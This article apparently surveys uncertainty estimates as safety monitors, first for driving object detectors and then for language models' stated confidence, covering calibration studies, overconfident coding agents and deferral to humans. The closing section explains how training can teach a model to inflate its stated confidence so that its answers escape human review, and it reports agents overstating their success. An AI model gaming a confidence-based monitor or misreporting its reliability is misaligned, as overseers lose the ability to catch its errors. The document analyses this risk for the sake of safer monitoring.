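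Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) tested uncertainty methods on image classification, using measures chosen for safety-critical use. The methods detected some of the unfamiliar inputs with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but the researchers concluded that uncertainty estimates alone were not enough to detect them reliably. This is compatible with the more favourable benchmark by Henne and colleagues, which Schwaiger co-wrote, because filtering out errors on familiar images is easier than recognising unfamiliar ones.

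The most serious problem for a safety case is that the detector and its monitor can fail for the same reason. Both usually depend on the same camera image, and often on the same internal features, so fog can cause an error and hide it from the monitor. An engineer who multiplies the two average failure rates will then claim too much. Suppose that 5% of driving takes place in fog:

| Condition | Share of driving | Detector errors per 10,000 | Share caught | Errors left per 10,000 |
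|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 5 | 95% | 0.25 |
| Fog | 5% | 105 | 50% | 52.5 |
| All driving | 100% | 10 | – | 2.9 |

The detector makes an error in one of every 1,000 cases overall, and the monitor's catch rate, averaged over driving time, is almost 93%. Multiplying the detector's error rate by the monitor's average miss rate gives one undetected error in about 13,800 cases. The true rate is one in 3,500, because over half of the errors occur in fog, where the monitor catches the smallest share of them. In fog, one case in 190 ends in an undetected error.

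### What the standards ask for

Separate road vehicle standards cover faults and limitations. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed circuit or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in fog.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe the chain of causes in ISO 21448. A triggering condition, such as fog, exposes a weakness in a component and leads to a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave dangerously. A monitor can stop the wrong output from causing dangerous behaviour. Clause 11 of the standard requires the manufacturer to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires the manufacturer to monitor vehicles in use to check its estimate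 of this risk and find new risks.

Uncertainty estimates are better suited to monitoring vehicles in the field than to handling unknown scenarios. A vehicle can send doubtful frames for analysis to the manufacturer, which still learns something if the estimate misses many of them. In unknown scenarios, the estimate would have to work on the inputs where test data provides the least support for it.

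Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, reviewed what several standards and regulations of the time said about testing perception:

- The 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 required manufacturers to identify triggering events and assess their effects, but left the design of perception tests to them. It acknowledged that it was probably insufficient above Level 2, where a human driver still supervises the system.
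- The voting draft of UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, asked for a safety case. Its claim about perception performance needed at least the rates of missed objects and false positives, and "other relevant metrics" could support it.
- A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways set a minimum field of view. The vehicle also had to detect conditions that reduce its range.

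Under the draft of UL 4600, a manufacturer could have submitted calibration error as an additional metric, but not in place of the miss rate. This is sensible because fog can lower calibration error while the detector misses more objects. The lane-keeping rule requires a monitor for conditions and does not depend on the detector's confidence. None of these provisions sets a limit on calibration error.

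Since that review, ISO 21448 has become a full vehicle standard, and UL has revised UL 4600. Abrecht and colleagues report that the idea of listing safety concerns also influenced ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification on AI in road vehicles. Their list has grown from nine concerns to fourteen.

Czarnecki and Salay proposed a more direct role for uncertainty, in which a hazard analysis would set the largest acceptable uncertainty for each perceived fact and driving situation. The limit would be stricter for a pothole deep enough to damage the vehicle than for slight roughness. They compared perception to measurement, where engineers have largely replaced claims of accuracy with stated uncertainties because the true value is usually unknown. They acknowledged that the argument structures and types of evidence for safety claims based on uncertainty did not yet exist.

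### Uncertainty that changes the driving decision

A detector can be very unsure about something that does not affect the vehicle. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, an error that standard metrics count the same as missing one directly in front of it. Abrecht and colleagues describe a detector that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, so the vehicle still behaves correctly.

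Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, turn this idea into a calculation. Their system, SIGMA, decides when a vehicle should consult a large, slow vision-language model in the cloud. It first plans a path around obstacles enlarged to allow for position uncertainty. It then samples other plausible positions for the obstacles, plans again for each, and compares the costs:

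expected planning gain = average of (J_base − J_sample) / J_base

Here J_base is the cost of the cautious plan and J_sample is the cost of the plan for one sampled scene. The cost rises with deviation from the intended path and with strong or abrupt control inputs. If a parked car may jut into the lane, the cautious plan might cost 12 and the plan for a sample with the car close to the kerb might cost 9, a gain of 25%. If 60% of the samples bring this gain and the rest bring none, the expected planning gain is 15%. For a car behind a barrier, the plan is the same wherever the car stands, so the gain is zero even if its position is uncertain by several metres. SIGMA consults the cloud model only when the expected gain outweighs the cost and delay of doing so.

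In the driving simulator CARLA, SIGMA made half as many unnecessary cloud requests as a system that sent them at fixed intervals. Its journey completion rate was more than 6% higher, and it finished up to 26.2% sooner when there were moving obstacles. These results measure efficiency and successful navigation, and Chen and colleagues do not present the method as evidence for a safety case.

A safety case could adopt the principle but would need a different calculation. SIGMA moves only the obstacles that the detector has found, so a missed pedestrian does not affect the expected gain, even though that pedestrian would change the decision more than anything else in the scene. The formula also averages gains and losses. If half the samples allow a plan with 20% lower cost and half require one with 20% higher cost, the expected gain is zero, although the vehicle ought to drive very differently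 in the two cases. The cautious baseline makes large losses uncommon, but only if the predicted variances are large enough.

Salay and colleagues apply the same principle in a form better suited to safety. Their hazardous misperception patterns cover only errors that would lead to a crash, including missed objects. Engineers must define the patterns before deployment, so they cannot use them to judge an unforeseen scene.

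### When partial credit is defensible

Taken together, the evidence supports giving a monitor credit for some errors, provided that the manufacturer meets several conditions:

1. It measures the catch rate on hazardous errors, including missed objects, and claims only the lower end of the confidence interval.
2. It calculates the remaining error rate separately for each condition and then combines the results, so that shared failures in fog or darkness stay visible.
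3. It detects the limits of the operating domain with a signal that does not depend on the detector, such as a visibility sensor or a second type of sensor.
4. It shows that the fallback is safe in traffic and that false alarms are rare enough for the vehicle to remain usable.
5. It checks the catch rate again after every change to the detector or the sensors, and keeps checking it in the field.

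In the example with 5% fog, a manufacturer that met these conditions could claim one remaining error in 40,000 cases for clear weather. It could not extend the claim to fog, where one case in 190 ends in an undetected error. It would have to keep the vehicle out of fog or add a sensor that works in fog.

Researchers disagree on whether such conditions are enough. Supporters of wrappers consider a statistical bound a proper basis for a safety argument, while Schwaiger and colleagues' conclusion implies that uncertainty estimates need an independent check for unfamiliar inputs. Willers and colleagues accept that reliable confidence can contribute to a safety case, but say it is still unknown when a safety concern has been sufficiently reduced. They add that engineers often cannot derive a metric's pass mark by analysis, and leave standards bodies to agree on one.

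## What this implies for trusting a language model's stated confidence

A language model can supply a confidence for its answers. A developer could use that number as a vehicle uses an object detector's score, letting the model act when confidence is high and passing other cases to a person. Whether this is safe depends partly on how the model produces the number.

### Three kinds of confidence

The network gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is a confidence in answer B, which is correct if the answer key also has B. In free text, the probability belongs to one exact wording. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.1, the three wordings together give the same answer a probability of 0.9, though none has more than 0.5 alone. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*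 (2025) therefore defines calibration on groups of answers with the same meaning. A model may be calibrated under one grouping and miscalibrated under another.

The second kind of confidence is agreement between repeated answers. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7, and the model counts as correct if that most common answer is right. This method needs a rule for when two answers match, much as dropout sampling in a detector needs a rule for grouping boxes.

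The third kind is a percentage that the model writes when the prompt asks for one, generated as text like the rest of the answer. "Correct" here means whatever the grader accepts, such as an answer that matches the key, a program that passes its tests or a proof that a checker verifies.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared all three in research agents, which are language models that search the web and read pages over many steps. The table shows how often, in percent, a random successful run of one model, GLM-4.7, had higher confidence than a random failed one. Guessing gives 50%. BrowseComp contains questions whose answers are hard to find online, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions:

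| Kind of confidence | BrowseComp | BrowseComp in Chinese | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, last step | 91.5 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 81.6 | 79.0 | 69.2 |
| Agreement in meaning, eight runs | 84.4 | 82.3 | 82.2 |

The model's stated percentage ranked runs best on both web benchmarks. Agreement across runs did better on the exam but required eight complete runs per question. These figures measure ranking, not calibration.

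### Calibration on hard exams

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer and a confidence on 2,500 questions. They calculated the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. For two bins with equal numbers of answers and gaps of 0 and 40 points, the ECE is 20% and the RMS error is 28%.

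Eight models tested in early 2025 had calibration errors of 73% to 89% and answered between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions correctly. This is partly because the test's organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Even a model with well-calibrated confidence on ordinary exams would look overconfident on questions chosen because it had failed them.

Newer models have lower errors. In April 2025, Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, later found many flawed questions and wrong reference answers in the exam, corrected them and tested the models again. The table gives percentages for the text-only questions:

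| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 40 | 46.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 45 | 43.3 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 55 | 38.8 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56 | 48.2 | 49 |

Flawed questions accounted for 7 to 9 points of each model's apparent calibration error, much as missing labels make a detector look more overconfident than it is. The corrections may favour the models slightly, because Zhai and colleagues found errors partly by looking at where models disagreed with the answer key.

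In more recent tests, some models are overconfident and others underconfident. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 points for the best-calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, and reached 59.6 points for another. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on naming the author of a text. The Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

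### Agents on long tasks

An agent's stated confidence is about the outcome of many steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files of real software. A second copy of each model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, but the true rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

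Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.01, but the corrected probabilities hardly help a developer decide which patches to accept. The reviewer ranked a successful patch above a failed one only 58% of the time, so a well-fitted correction has to give nearly every patch a probability close to the base rate of 35%.

Confidence stated in the middle of a task was also a poor predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, in successful and failed attempts alike. In the study by Li and colleagues, stated confidence ranked runs correctly 85% of the time at the end, averaged over all models and benchmarks, but no measure exceeded 60% at the halfway point. They attribute this to agents changing direction. In 87% of BrowseComp runs, the agent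 abandoned a line of search, so its earlier confidence referred to an approach it no longer used.

Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to restart the task, which worked better than intervening partway. That suits research, where a developer can discard a bad answer, but it comes too late if an agent has already deleted files or sent a payment.

### The effect of post-training

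Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer, often using reinforcement learning to reward good outputs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, and that post-training makes their calibration worse. One cause is that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. Another is that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

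Reinforcement learning may worsen a model's calibration only on unfamiliar questions. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied it to the small model Qwen3-4B. Expected calibration error fell from 16.9% to 13.2% on competition mathematics but rose from 21.8% to 27.2% on graduate-level science questions outside the training domain, although accuracy there improved. A version of the training that also rewarded well-separated confidence lowered the calibration error on mathematics to 5.6% and kept the error on the science questions at its original level.

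Developers can also reward calibration directly, for example with a Brier score on the stated percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this works poorly when a model's stated percentages fall in a narrow range, because the model then seldom tries other values during training. It proposes first teaching the model to use a wider range. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind covered confidence in single answers, not in whether an agent would eventually succeed at a long task.

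### New topics, languages and prompts

Rewording the instructions alone can invalidate a confidence threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold for answering that was meant to keep the error rate below 10%. The error rate was 7.8% with a prompt rephrased in formal language, but 20.3% with one that asked for explicit reasoning steps. Refitting the threshold on answers to the reasoning prompt lowered its error rate to 6.7%.

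Evidence is mixed on whether calibration carries over to new data. In *RL-ARC* (2026), a confidence estimator fitted on one dataset worked well there but not consistently on others. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on one set of content-moderation decisions and reports better calibration, including on a second set. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated on some languages and tested on others. Its method, based on agreement between answers, had an expected calibration error of 8%, compared with 14% for token probabilities.

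Two papers connect this problem to computer vision. *CALIBER* (2026) cites the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as its reason for testing confidence on new question sets. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tests the same training method on corrupted photographs and on a language model given new question sets, and mentions automated driving in bad weather as a motivation.

### Deferring to a human

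*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) sets out a basic rule in which the model answers a question if its corrected confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise refers it to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong, coverage is 60% and risk is 5%. The paper adds a statistical bound on the risk, but it tests small models on multiple-choice questions, which are simple to grade.

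Published safety arguments in which a developer relies on a model's confidence in this way are hard to find. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) instead uses "confidence" to mean how sure an assessor should be of the safety argument.

Using confidence scores only to sort outputs requires less evidence than trusting them as probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* groups outputs by confidence, checks a representative sample from each group and estimates overall accuracy from the samples. Badly calibrated scores make this audit less efficient but don't make its estimate wrong. Even very overconfident scores can be useful for sorting. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave 87 open mathematical conjectures an average probability of 62% and solved nine. It solved three of the nine conjectures it had rated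 at 80% or more, but only two of the 42 rated below 60%.

### What carries over from object detectors

*CALIBER* and *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* draw some of the parallels between language models and detectors, but the rest are inferences from separate bodies of research. The prompt experiment supports the first parallel, that engineers should fit corrections on data similar to what the system will process. For a language model, this means refitting when the prompt changes, as well as when the model, topic or language changes.

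Measuring accuracy at the confidence threshold in use also matters. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) examined a model called Laya, which chooses among fixed options. On questions with at least 11 options, Laya gave 184 answers a confidence of 0.99 or more, and only 82.1% were right. Accepting all of them would have let through 33 errors. Recalibration lowered the group's average confidence to 0.83, close to its accuracy, but could not identify which answers were wrong.

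A confidence threshold for human review catches few errors if it is set too low. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions that required searching for evidence. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had stated confidence above 80% and only 15 had stated confidence below 50%. Referring every answer below 50% to a person would have caught 9% of the errors.

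Some errors have no confidence score. The study's calibration table leaves out answers without a numerical confidence, and *Frontier models need only one text* excludes refusals. An omission is the closest equivalent of a missed object in detection. If a model summarises a patient's record and leaves out a drug allergy, it has made no statement to which it could attach a low confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

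A monitor that shares the model's weaknesses is also suspect here. Kaddour and colleagues used the same model to write and review code, but using models from different companies would not have solved the problem. When the three models predicted, before any code existed, whether a task would succeed, they agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Software tests, proof checkers and human reviewers are more independent.

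### Where the comparison fails

Detection researchers can compute IoU for any pair of boxes, even if they disagree about the right cut-off, but no comparable rule exists for grading a partly correct legal memo or research report. Humanity's Last Exam avoids this problem by banning open-ended questions, so calibration errors measured on it do not cover much of what people use language models for. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of grading rule can substantially change which uncertainty method scores best.

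Dataset shift is also harder to define for text than for images. A manufacturer can list fog, darkness and new cities in advance, and a sensor can measure visibility. It is not obvious from the formal prompt and the reasoning prompt that one would preserve the error limit and the other would double it. With agents, their own actions also determine what they observe next, as *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out. Changing the agent therefore changes its data, even if its tasks stay the same.

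The largest difference from object detectors is that training can change a language model's stated confidence in response to how people use it. Suppose a developer refers every answer with a stated confidence below 80% to a person, and trains the model with a reward of 1 point for each correct answer that isn't referred and 0 for all others. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets 0 points if it states 30%, but 0.3 points on average if it states 90%. Training on this reward would teach it to overstate its confidence. A prompt that explains what happens to low-confidence answers might have a similar effect without training, since the stated percentage is text that depends on the prompt.

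A detector's scores can also change in training, but engineers do not normally reward a detector for avoiding a fallback. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's token-level confidence as the training reward and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A developer who trained a model this way and then monitored it with the same signal would need labelled answers collected after the training to show that high confidence still meant a correct answer.
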